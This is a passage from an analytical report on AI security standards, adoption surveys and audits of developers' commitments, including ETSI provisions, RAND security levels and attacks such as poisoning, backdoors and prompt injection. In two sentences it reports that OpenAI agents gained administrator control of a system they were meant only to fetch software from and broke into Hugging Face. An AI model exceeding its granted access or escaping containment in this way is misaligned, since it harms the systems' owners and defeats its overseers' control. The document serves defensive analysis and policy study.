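| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions | Provisions containing "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
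| Deployment | Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

ETSI defines its verbs in a separate set of drafting rules. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The rules forbid "must" except in quotations. The provisions hardly use "may" or "can", so an organisation's obligations depend on whether a provision uses "shall" or "should". Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

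Recommendations are most common in the maintenance phase. Operators "shall" log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for anomalies or signs of poisoning is only recommended ("should"). An operator could therefore conform without ever reading its logs. The insurer, for example, might not notice that claims for leaking washing machines had tripled in a year, even if its logs showed the increase.

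### What a threat model has to cover

Provision 5.1.3-1 requires threat analysis and risk management ("shall") but only recommends regular reviews and coverage of data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion ("should"). In model inversion, an attacker works out sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.

An insurer that analysed only stolen passwords and denial-of-service attacks would meet the requirement but ignore the recommendation. This misreading of the provision is realistic, because Bieringer and colleagues interviewed practitioners who thought this way.

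Provision 5.1.2-2 partly closes the gap. Developers and operators "shall" design their systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. A company that had never considered poisoning would struggle to show that its system was designed to withstand it. However, the provision sets no test or threshold. It may also be impossible to meet if taken literally, since David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

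ETSI seems to accept this elsewhere, in Provision 5.1.3-4, which says that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied controls. ETSI doesn't specify what the risk is higher than, but presumably means ordinary software. The two provisions are compatible only if "withstand" means limiting the damage from attacks rather than stopping every one.

The next table matches six common attacks with the closest provisions. An API is an interface through which other programs can query a model.

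| Attack | Closest provisions | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Cover it in the threat model | Should |
| | Record where public training data came from | Shall |
| Backdoor | Publish hashes so that users can check a model's files | Shall |
| | Repeat the evaluations of a released model before using it | Shall |
| Evasion | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Shall |
| Prompt injection | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall |
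| Model extraction | Protect APIs that outsiders use, for example by limiting queries | Shall |
| | Check whether outputs let users reverse-engineer the model | Should |
| Membership inference | Cover it in the threat model | Should |
| | Protect APIs that outsiders use | Shall |

None of the provisions mentions evasion or prompt injection by name, although ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Some provisions apply to these attacks, but an analyst who didn't already know about them might not learn of them from the standard.

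The backdoor provisions are weaker than their wording suggests. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing hashes could expose a swapped model, but not a backdoor that entered through the developer's own training data, because the hashes would match. Repeating the evaluations might not reveal it either, as Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents showed.

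### Passing on threats that the developer cannot fix

Under provision 5.1.3-2, a developer that identifies a security threat it can't resolve must tell the operator, which can then include the threat in its own threat model. The operator must then tell end-users. The message "should" describe the risk in detail, along with its possible effects and what to do about it.

This duty addresses a problem that Kumar and colleagues found, in which organisations that rented machine learning expected the provider to deal with attacks. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's language model warns that a letter could contain hidden instructions. The insurer would then know that it couldn't rely on the supplier to deal with such an attack, and could limit the assistant's access to the payment system.

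Passing the warning on to end-users is more awkward. Claims handlers use the assistant and ought to know about the weakness, but claimants may also count as end-users, and some of them would learn from a detailed notice how to attack it. Because giving the details is only recommended, the insurer could brief its handlers fully and give the public a short general warning.

The ETSI standard is unclear about where people who only receive a decision fit. It has a category of "affected entities", but defines them as those "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on the systems' output. This definition is nearly the opposite of what the name suggests and is probably a drafting error.

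The duty also applies only to threats the developer has identified. Because covering poisoning is only a "should", a supplier can leave it out of its threat model and then have no poisoning threat to report. The insurer might take the supplier's silence as reassurance.

### Recording public training data

ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. A sub-provision recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection.

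The recommended details matter more than the general requirement. Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain and serves altered images from it for two weeks in March. Once the attack is reported, a developer that recorded addresses and download times can check whether it downloaded images from that domain during those weeks. A developer that recorded only "public web images, spring" may have met the requirement, but it can't tell whether the attack affected its model. Exact times are even more useful when an attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before the site takes a snapshot, because the false text may be live for only a few minutes.

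These records help after someone else has found a poisoning attack and the developer must decide whether to retrain. They do not prevent or detect poisoning.

The rule would not help with the insurer's fraud ring, because insurance claims are not public data. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is more relevant. Under it, developers, operators and data custodians "shall" check and sanitise data, and do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Quarterly retraining on recent claims would seem to count as such a revision.

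### "Shall" in a standard that nobody has to use

An organisation has to follow the "shall" provisions of EN 304 223 only if it claims to conform to the standard, but others can require that claim. If a hospital buys diagnostic software under a contract that requires conformity, a supplier that skips the threat analysis breaches it. The hospital's remedy would come from contract law, not from ETSI. Legislators could likewise refer to a standard in law.

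Even a company that claims conformity has a lot of freedom. Operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk. Protection for confidential training data and weights has to be "proportionate", and developers provide security patches "where possible". Two insurers could both conform even if one let its assistant pay out up to £50 without approval and the other allowed up to £5,000.

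A standard that covers both hospital chatbots and fraud detectors has to leave companies some freedom. A fixed payment limit, for example, would make no sense for most of the systems it covers. Because of this freedom, a customer can learn from a claim of conformity which subjects a company has considered, but much less about how secure its product is.

### Three provisions at the insurer

The insurer could apply three of the "shall" provisions as follows.

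| Provision | What the insurer would do | Evidence that it did so |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1: analyse threats and manage risks | Work through the data flows for the classifier and the assistant, then decide how to respond to each threat | A dated threat model with a decision and a responsible person for each threat, and proof that staff carried out the decisions |
| 5.1.2-6: grant only the permissions a system needs, and assess their risks | Stop the assistant from opening other customers' policies or approving payments while it reads a claimant's letter | A written risk assessment, the live systems' access settings, and a test letter whose hidden instructions the payment system refuses to carry out |
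| 5.2.1-4.1: check and sanitise data, and repeat this when revising a model | Investigate a random sample of automatically paid claims before each round of training | Records of the claims that handlers investigated, what they found and which labels they corrected |

The insurer could more easily show an auditor weaker evidence, such as a policy stating that it carries out threat modelling or an instruction telling the assistant never to open other customers' files. The policy doesn't prove that anyone did the modelling, and the instruction works only if the model obeys it, which prompt injection can prevent.

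The insurer could argue that it meets the wording of the data provision by running a program that deletes claims with missing dates, since that is a check on data. But the program wouldn't serve the provision's purpose, because every claim from the fraud ring is complete and correctly formatted and would pass. To find out whether the insurer could resist poisoning, an auditor would have to ask what the checks could detect.

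ETSI has published a companion guide, TR 104 128, to help organisations interpret the provisions. One of its worked examples is a medium-sized software company with a machine-learning fraud detector, which is close to the insurer's case. Organisations don't have to follow the guide to conform.

The insurer would hold all of this evidence internally. A reader of EN 304 223 can learn what a conforming company should have, but not whether any company has it or whether two companies understand a provision the same way. For example, the participant who told Bieringer and colleagues that a backdoor was a malicious Python module might sincerely report having dealt with backdoors. The reader also can't tell from the text whether following it reduces fraud.

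### Comparing what the frameworks cover

Researchers have also compared the catalogues with one another. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, took 52 case studies from ATLAS and coded them against the categories in OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. They found substantial but uneven agreement, with three kinds of gap:

- ATLAS had few cases for some of OWASP's categories.
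- Some weaknesses were specific to one kind of input or output.
- OWASP's list did not capture what attackers do to prepare.

The last gap probably reflects the catalogues' different purposes. ATLAS covers an attack from the beginning, including steps such as building a copy of the target model. OWASP lists weaknesses in an application, which do not include an attacker's preparations on another computer. The insurer's developers would not need to know about those preparations to decide what to fix, but its security team would want to when looking for early signs of an attack.

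A shortage of ATLAS cases for an OWASP category is harder to interpret. The weakness might be rare or underreported, and neither explanation would make OWASP wrong to include it. The comparison also doesn't show how well either catalogue works for an analyst, because Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared the documents, not threat models that people had written with them.

The insurer would need more than OWASP's language-model list because its classifier, unlike its assistant, is not a language-model application. A fraudster can reword a claim until the classifier accepts it, without attacking a language model.

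Cisco, which sells security products, made a broader comparison to introduce its own framework. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates several frameworks on seven subjects.

| Subject | ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
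| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Several kinds of data, such as text and images | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

Cisco chose the seven subjects for the comparison, rated the frameworks and gave its own full marks. At least four of the subjects closely match the design principles that Chang and colleagues set for the framework, so it was almost certain to do well on them. Cisco also marked ATLAS down for omitting content safety (harmful or toxic material), which is outside the purpose of a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A company choosing a framework would do better to list its own threats first and then see which catalogues describe them.

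The row on agents is more useful, because NIST has decided to concentrate on agents in its next taxonomy, which suggests that it also saw a need for more on the subject. Chang and colleagues did not rate EN 304 223, but none of its 72 provisions mentions agents. The rule on permissions would still apply to an agent and would be a good reason to restrict the insurer's assistant. It would have been less useful on its own against the agents at OpenAI, which gained administrator control of a system they were supposed to use only to fetch software.

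## Surveys of adoption by organisations

Two surveys from late 2025 give different estimates of how many organisations take steps to secure the AI they use. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 24% of the UK businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for it. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier.

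| | UK survey | Forum survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 2,112 businesses, of which 1,154 had fewer than ten employees | 804 executives and experts in 92 countries |
| When | August to December 2025 | 25 August to 1 October 2025 |
| What the question covered | Practices or processes to manage the security risks of using AI | A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment |
| Share answering yes | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI | 64% |

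The surveys' dates overlap, so a change in behaviour between them can't explain the gap. Both figures could be accurate, because the surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people. Both also ended before agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so neither shows how companies reacted.

### Small firms and security chiefs

Ipsos, a research company, carried out the UK survey for the government, mostly by telephone. It chose businesses at random and weighted the answers to match the size, sector and region of UK businesses as a whole. Most UK businesses have only a handful of staff, so the headline percentages mainly describe firms of that size. Among all businesses, 30% had assessed their cyber security risks, compared with 72% of those with at least 250 employees.

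The World Economic Forum surveyed a very different group. It reports that 316 of its 804 respondents were chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organisation's security, and another 105 were chief executives. An organisation that employs a security chief has already decided to spend money on security. The Forum also counts employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, so a company with 900 employees would be in its smallest group and DSIT's largest.

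The two groups also differed in how much they used AI. In the Forum's survey, 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cyber security, while only 21% of UK businesses had adopted any AI tools.

Both surveys included a question about suppliers, which gives a rough idea of how much the size of the organisations matters. In the Forum's survey, 66% of organisations evaluated their suppliers' security. In the UK, 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Counting only large UK businesses therefore narrows the gap between the surveys by about two-thirds, from 51 percentage points to 18. The questions were not identical, and the proportion could be different for AI, but size probably explains much of the gap in the AI figures too.

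### From 24% to 7%

DSIT's 24% leaves out businesses with no interest in AI. The businesses using, adopting or considering it made up 31% of the total, so the share of all UK businesses with security practices for AI was:

$$0.24\times0.31\approx0.07$$

Based on DSIT's estimates for the whole population, that is about 7%, or roughly 100,000 businesses. Carelessness does not explain all of the other 93%, since 45% of businesses said AI was irrelevant to them.

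The 24% may also be too harsh on businesses that already use AI, because a firm that is only considering AI has nothing to protect yet. The 31% consisted of 21% that had adopted some AI tools, 4% that were in the process of adopting them and 6% that were considering it. If every business with security practices belonged to the first group, the share among businesses that had adopted AI would be:

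$$\frac{0.24\times0.31}{0.21}\approx0.35$$

At most about a third of the UK businesses that had adopted AI tools reported any security practices for them. The actual share may be lower, because some firms draw up security rules before they adopt any AI tools.

Another 38% of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI planned to introduce such practices within 12 months, while 31% had no plans to. The UK figure would rise from 24% to 62%, close to the Forum's, if all the businesses with plans carried them out, which seems unlikely. Businesses can also give up existing practices. For example, the share of firms with 10 to 49 employees that assessed their cyber security risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year.

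### What counts as a yes

The insurer could honestly answer yes to both surveys without having thought about attacks on its classifier. If its purchasing team sends every AI supplier a form asking where the supplier stores data and how staff log in, the insurer has a process for assessing AI tools before deployment, as the World Economic Forum worded its question. If it also forbids staff to paste customers' records into public chatbots, it has a security practice for AI and would count in DSIT's survey. Neither measure would stop a fraud ring from poisoning the claims data.

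Conversely, an insurer that built its own classifier and carefully checked the training data might have no process for assessing tools it buys, and so would answer no to the Forum's question.

The Forum's follow-up question is more informative because it divides the 64% into 40% that reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% that assessed them only once. A single assessment soon goes out of date if a supplier updates its model or a company retrains its own every three months, as the insurer does. Figures from a single year can't show a change, although the Forum treats the 40% as a clear sign of progress.

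Publicity for a survey can also present respondents' opinions as their experiences. The Forum's report states that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, and its chart describes this as a perception. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), states that the same 87% had "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities. Respondents could believe that the risk was growing worldwide without having found any such vulnerabilities in their own organisations.

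### The rise from 37% to 64%

The World Economic Forum concludes from its two surveys that organisations are taking AI security more seriously, but it did not survey the same people each time. The 37% figure comes from its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had 321 qualified respondents. For the later report, the Forum received 873 responses from 99 countries and kept 804.

The rise was 27 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points between two random samples of these sizes, but these samples were not random, so the mix of organisations may also have changed.

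Suppose that in both years 80% of big organisations and 30% of small ones had a process for assessing AI tools. To produce the Forum's two figures, the share of big organisations in the survey would have had to grow from 14% to 68%. Such a large shift seems unlikely, so at least part of the rise is probably real, though how much is uncertain. The rise applies to the kind of organisation whose leaders answer the Forum's surveys.

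### The UK's earlier survey

For the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (DSIT, 2024), conducted in early 2024, the research company IFF interviewed 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 current users, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure.

Comparing this 40% with the later 24% makes it look as though UK businesses became less careful. The two surveys can't support that conclusion.

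| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses asked about AI practices | Current users | Those using, adopting or considering AI |
| Selection | 50 from each of seven groups of industries | Random sample across the economy |
| Weighting | None | By size, sector and region |
| Practices the question covered | Those explicitly about the AI in use | Those that manage the risks of using AI |
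| Share answering yes | 40% | 24% |

DSIT deliberately included extra medium-sized and large businesses in 2024. It considered weighting the results to correct for this but decided the sample was too small. The smallest businesses were less likely to have specific practices for AI: 31% of those with fewer than ten employees had them, compared with 40% of the whole group.

The businesses in the 2024 survey were also unusually conscious of security. Of these, 29% said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme, compared with 5% in the 2023 breaches survey, which used a representative sample. They were therefore probably more likely than businesses in general to have security practices for AI.

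Refusals may also have affected the results, since more businesses refused to take part (486) than completed an interview (350). The 3% response rate makes participation look lower than it was, because it counts all 10,924 businesses called, including about half that interviewers never reached and another 1,059 that had no plans to use AI.

#### What the businesses were doing

The 2024 survey is more useful for understanding what businesses meant by a security practice. Interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had, or intended to have, specific practices for AI to describe those practices. According to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, the interviewers did not read out a list of possible answers.

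| Practice | Businesses |
|---|---|
| Firewalls for AI | 27% |
| Not sharing personal data with third parties | 19% |
| Using an outside provider | 9% |
| Logins or passwords | 7% |
| Policies on how staff use AI | 7% |
| Protection built into the software | 6% |
| AI tools that detect attacks | 5% |
| Data-protection risk assessment | 5% |
| Cyber Essentials accreditation | 3% |
| Cyber insurance | 2% |
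| Staff training | 2% |
| Don't know | 29% |

The most common answer was "don't know". Some interviewees did not work in IT, although they had said they were the right person to discuss cyber security. Most of the other answers describe conventional security, and tools that use AI to detect attacks protect the network, not the AI. The list does not include threat modelling, checks on training data or tests for prompt injection. A few businesses may have had such measures without mentioning them, but the 40% figure does not mean that 40% had analysed how someone could attack their models.

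Conventional measures may have been enough for many of these businesses. AI users named ChatGPT more often than any other product, at 38%. A small firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters has no training data of its own to poison, and its main worry should be what staff type into the chatbot. Among businesses without specific practices, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 10% said their general security covered it. Another 14% gave a weaker reason, that they had not considered the question or didn't know enough about it.

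DSIT also asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products. No particular features came to mind for 39%, and another 33% were unsure. Like the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, many of these businesses relied on their providers but could not say what they expected from them.

### What sellers know and what customers do

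Companies that sell AI security gave the most encouraging answers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the research company Pye Tait interviewed 50 firms that sell AI security services in the UK for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Of these, 92% had heard of the UK's AI security code and 86% knew of the European standard based on it.

Half of the firms named the Code when asked what guidance they referred to in creating or selling their services. The interviewers had not yet mentioned the Code, so this is stronger evidence than a yes to a direct question. But only eight firms (16%) said they referred to the Code when dealing with clients, so most of the firms' customers might never hear about it from them.

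The 50 firms made up a large part of a small market; earlier research had identified 111 providers. DSIT does not claim they were statistically representative. Firms that follow government guidance may have been more willing to take part in a government survey.

Even a perfect survey of sellers would not measure adoption by customers. Security companies need to know about new codes because the codes help them find business. Their customers have other priorities, and many never buy specialist advice. A seller's knowledge of the Code also doesn't show how many clients it has, which might be 500 or none.

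DSIT's Software Security Code of Practice sets out principles for ordinary software that are similar to those in the AI code. In the market study, 81% of companies selling software security had heard of it, compared with 22% of UK businesses in the breaches survey. The gap may be smaller or larger for the AI code, but the 92% figure for sellers is clearly a poor guide to how many ordinary businesses know about that code.

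Businesses that know about government security guidance often do not act on it. Among UK businesses that recognised at least one piece of guidance, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing. The share recognising at least one piece rose from 38% to 58% in a year, but the addition of two new codes to the list that interviewers read out may explain some of the increase.

Sellers most often reported offering penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a client's system. They often offered threat modelling too, although less consistently for AI than for ordinary software. Asked what would encourage them to offer more, 70% of the AI security firms named greater demand from clients and 51% named legislation. These firms would profit from both, so their answers are weak evidence that customers need more services. The answers do suggest that many customers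 were not yet asking for such services.

### Certificates and controls

Cyber Essentials shows how much a measure of adoption depends on which stage it captures. Organisations can get a certificate under the scheme if they have basic controls in five areas:

- firewalls
- secure settings on devices and software
- limits on what each user can access
- protection against malware
- prompt software updates

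Cyber Essentials Plus, a stricter version of Cyber Essentials, adds a technical test by an outside assessor. Cyber Essentials is not specific to AI, but it is much older than the AI codes, and DSIT has measured adoption of both the scheme and its controls.

| 2025/26 breaches survey | All businesses | Businesses with at least 250 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 17% | 64% |
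| Reported controls in all five areas | 24% | 70% |
| Said they adhered to Cyber Essentials | 5% | 35% |
| Said they adhered to Cyber Essentials Plus | 2% | 12% |

More businesses reported having all five Cyber Essentials controls than had heard of the scheme, so at least 7% of businesses must have had the controls without knowing of it. These businesses had reached the third stage of adoption (practice in place) without the first (awareness). A count of certificates would leave them out, along with many others that knew about the scheme but never applied.

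The 24% may be too high, though. DSIT calculated it by matching businesses' answers about individual controls to the scheme's five areas, and nobody inspected the businesses. An assessor might find a problem that the answers missed, such as an old laptop that has not been updated for a year.

DSIT's summary describes 5% of businesses as "holding" Cyber Essentials, but the question was whether respondents recalled adhering to it, and no one checked their answers against a register of certificates. Another 18%, each the person with the most responsibility for security in their organisation, did not know whether it adhered to Cyber Essentials, its stricter version or ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

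Businesses also seek certificates for reasons other than security. Some organisations DSIT interviewed wanted one because clients asked for it, or because insurance would cost more without it. One charity called the stricter certificate "a means to an end". A large manufacturer couldn't qualify because its machines ran on old software, however well it protected them in other ways. The share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year. Such pressure can increase the number of certificates faster than it improves security.

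Counts of AI certificates would have the same limits. An insurer might check its training data thoroughly and never pay for an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Another might get the certificate because a large client demanded it, after an audit that covered its management process but did not test whether its classifier could resist poisoning.

The UK surveys contain little data on the use of named AI frameworks. In 2024, 14% of the 350 businesses said they followed "any" NIST standard. These could include NIST's general cybersecurity guidance, so the figure does not measure use of its AI Risk Management Framework. Two of the 50 AI security firms said they referred to ISO/IEC 42001, which does not mean they were certified.

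### A simulated test of NIST's framework

Surveys can show that more organisations know about a framework than use it, but they rarely explain why. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) looked for reasons by having a language model play the staff of a lender trying to apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

They used GPT-5.5 to play four roles: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the person who runs the AI system. The lender had either a conventional model that scored loan applications or a language-model assistant that helped staff assess them. Each role then faced three problems:

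- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group
- staff relying too heavily on the system as their way of working drifted

The researchers generated five responses for each of 24 combinations of role, system and problem, and used a language model to score the 120 responses. All of them received full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks. The model then assessed whether each response would improve how the organisation oversaw the system, for instance by getting a problem to someone who could fix it. Only 57 passed, and 22 of those also gave a convincing account of how the risk would fall.

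| Role | Responses judged to improve oversight, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 |
| Business-line executive | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 |
| Person running the system | 3 |

The type of system made little difference to this first judgement, with 27 of 60 responses passing for the scoring model and 30 of 60 for the assistant. It mattered more for reducing risk, where 17 responses passed for the scoring model and 5 for the assistant. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that the framework suits a scoring model better because staff can check and change its scores and thresholds. The assistant's risks depend on how people use it, so it is harder to decide what to correct.

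Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes entirely from language models. Simons and Broniatowski say they were not trying to predict how real staff would behave. Their simulated employees also knew unusually well who was responsible for what, whereas a real middle manager may not know whom to tell.

The scoring made the difference between roles likely from the start, because a response passed only if it connected a problem to somebody with the power to act, and the top executive already had that power. The very small probabilities reported for such a pattern arising by chance therefore apply to GPT-5.5 and the scoring rules, not to lenders. None of the three problems involved an attacker, so any lesson for security is indirect.

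The test is still a useful source of hypotheses. One is that the people who first notice a problem often can't do anything about it. Researchers could examine this at a company like the insurer by finding cases in which a claims handler reported a suspicious pattern and checking whether anyone then changed the payment limits or the training data. Another is that companies find frameworks harder to apply to language-model assistants than to scoring models. A future survey could test this by asking each company about the two kinds of system separately, including when a security review last led it to change one of them.

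## Audits of AI developers' published security commitments

Outsiders can check large AI developers a little more closely than the organisations that answered those surveys, which nobody inspected, because large developers have made public promises and publish documents about their models. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. One commitment was to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models.

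Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

The White House set out the commitments in three pages, without stating what a company would have to do to keep them. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the text describes, and 0 otherwise. News reports and leaks didn't count as evidence.

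The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other proof of origin for audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 3 | 35% |
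| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% for model weights comes from the paper's abstract, which counts 11 companies at zero, including Palantir. The paper's detailed results give 23% because Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, automatically passes all three indicators, leaving ten companies at zero. Neither treatment is ideal, because a zero suggests that Palantir neglected weights it may not have, and a full score credits it with protection it never described. Automatic passes also explain much of the 92% for watermarks, since many of the companies had no models that produce audio or images.

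Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people assigning ones and zeros at random, in about equal numbers, would have agreed half the time, so small differences between companies, such as Anthropic meeting 24 indicators and OpenAI 25, mean little.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten developers. Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence of sharing information, which could add up to two indicators, or 7 percentage points, to a developer's score. This explains at most about a fifth of the gap.

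The method follows the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. According to Wang and colleagues, such scorecards almost always find large differences between companies, and all are limited by a lack of information about what happens inside those companies. Wang and colleagues also cite some evidence that scorecards are useful to campaigners. Kogen's 2024 study found that an older index of technology and telecoms companies gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. That finding does not establish that scorecards make systems more secure.

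### How Anthropic scored 67% on weight security

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each passed two of the three indicators on model weights, the best result apart from Palantir's automatic passes. Much depended on the wording of a company's documents, as Anthropic's result shows.

| Indicator | What Anthropic had published | Anthropic's score | Companies that passed, leaving out Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
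| Keeps weights in a secure environment | It was introducing controls that require two people to act together, along with other measures to protect weights | 1 | 4 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme | 1 | 1 |
| Limits access to weights to staff who need it | It described tools for managing access, but not specifically a restriction on access to weights | 0 | 3 |

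The eight passes in the last column, out of 48 possible, make up the 17%.

Anthropic earned its point for insider threats by indicating that it had a programme, but Wang and colleagues could not test whether the programme would catch an employee copying files. Anthropic's zero for access is equally uncertain, because a company that requires two people to approve sensitive actions probably also restricts who can reach the weights. Meta wrote that it intended to introduce insider-threat detection but scored zero because it gave no evidence of having done so.

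Wang and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model. Meta, which scored zero on weights, was assessed on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Meta would have had weights to protect before their release, but a thief gains nothing by stealing them afterwards.

A high overall score can hide poor weight security. Weight security accounts for only three of the 30 indicators, so a company could fail all three and still score 90%. Meta scored 67% overall despite scoring zero on weight security. A hospital or an insurer choosing a supplier would need to look at the indicators that affect its own risks. None of the 30 covers whether a developer can contain its own agents during testing, so OpenAI's top score did not show whether its sandboxes would hold in July 2026.

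### Secrecy as an explanation for low scores

Wang and colleagues accept the objection that a company might protect its weights well without telling anyone how. They note that only the public-reporting commitment included a promise to publish information, and that some companies may have kept quiet about security to avoid helping attackers.

The share of measures that an audit of public documents can find is roughly

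$$S = p \times q$$

where *p* is the share that companies have in place and *q* is the share of those that they disclose. A score of 17% could mean that companies had 17% of the measures and disclosed them all. It could also mean that they had 85% and disclosed one in five.

Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so other companies could probably disclose as much without harm. This argument is convincing for basic facts, since a thief would learn little from hearing that a developer has an insider-risk programme, but a lot from a list of the employees who can open the weights or a description of the alarms. It supports more disclosure, but does not show that companies lack the measures they leave undisclosed.

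The scores for flaw reporting provide a rough check on the secrecy explanation. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to tell them about it, so *q* should be close to 1. Yet the average score was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy can't explain that result, which suggests that some companies had not done what they promised. They may still have protected their model weights, because a developer has its own commercial reasons to prevent theft.

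Scores based on documents can also overstate security. If all 16 companies published a short statement on each of the three indicators, the average could rise to 100% without any model weights becoming safer. Companies also sometimes gave themselves more credit than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to find flaws, but it received no point because it did not specify that its reward programme covered its AI systems.

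Wang and colleagues recommend that governments word commitments precisely, match them to each company's role, and require evidence that the public can verify. Companies could, for instance, publish a report after six months listing what they had done about each commitment. The paper praises Anthropic for a web page that matched its commitments to its actions. Anthropic still maintains an account of this kind, which it updated in July 2026, but the company writes it and chooses the evidence.

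Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the voluntary commitments a good first step that was quicker and more flexible than legislation, and companies also expressed support. Those are fair reasons to start with voluntary commitments, but weaker reasons to leave them unchecked, because laws and voluntary commitments both require some way to find out whether companies comply.

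### RAND's five security levels

Even a full score on weight security would not show which attackers a company could stop, because defences that defeat a hobbyist may be useless against an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, addresses this by defining five security levels by which attackers a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
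|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies carrying out standard operations |
| SL5 | The world's most capable cyber institutions carrying out top-priority operations |

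RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. With the experts' help, it rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level at which attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably out of reach for attackers less capable than the state-backed groups considered at security level 4 (SL4), so a company aiming for SL3 can omit defences against them.

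The levels build on one another. A company at SL1 controls access to its sensitive files and logs who opens them. At SL2 it stores weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines, and has outsiders review its security. At SL3 authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company has an insider-threat programme.

SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. This works because the weights are enormous and a model's answers are small. The time *T* needed to copy a file of size *S* through a connection with a maximum rate *r* is

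$$T = \frac{S}{r}$$

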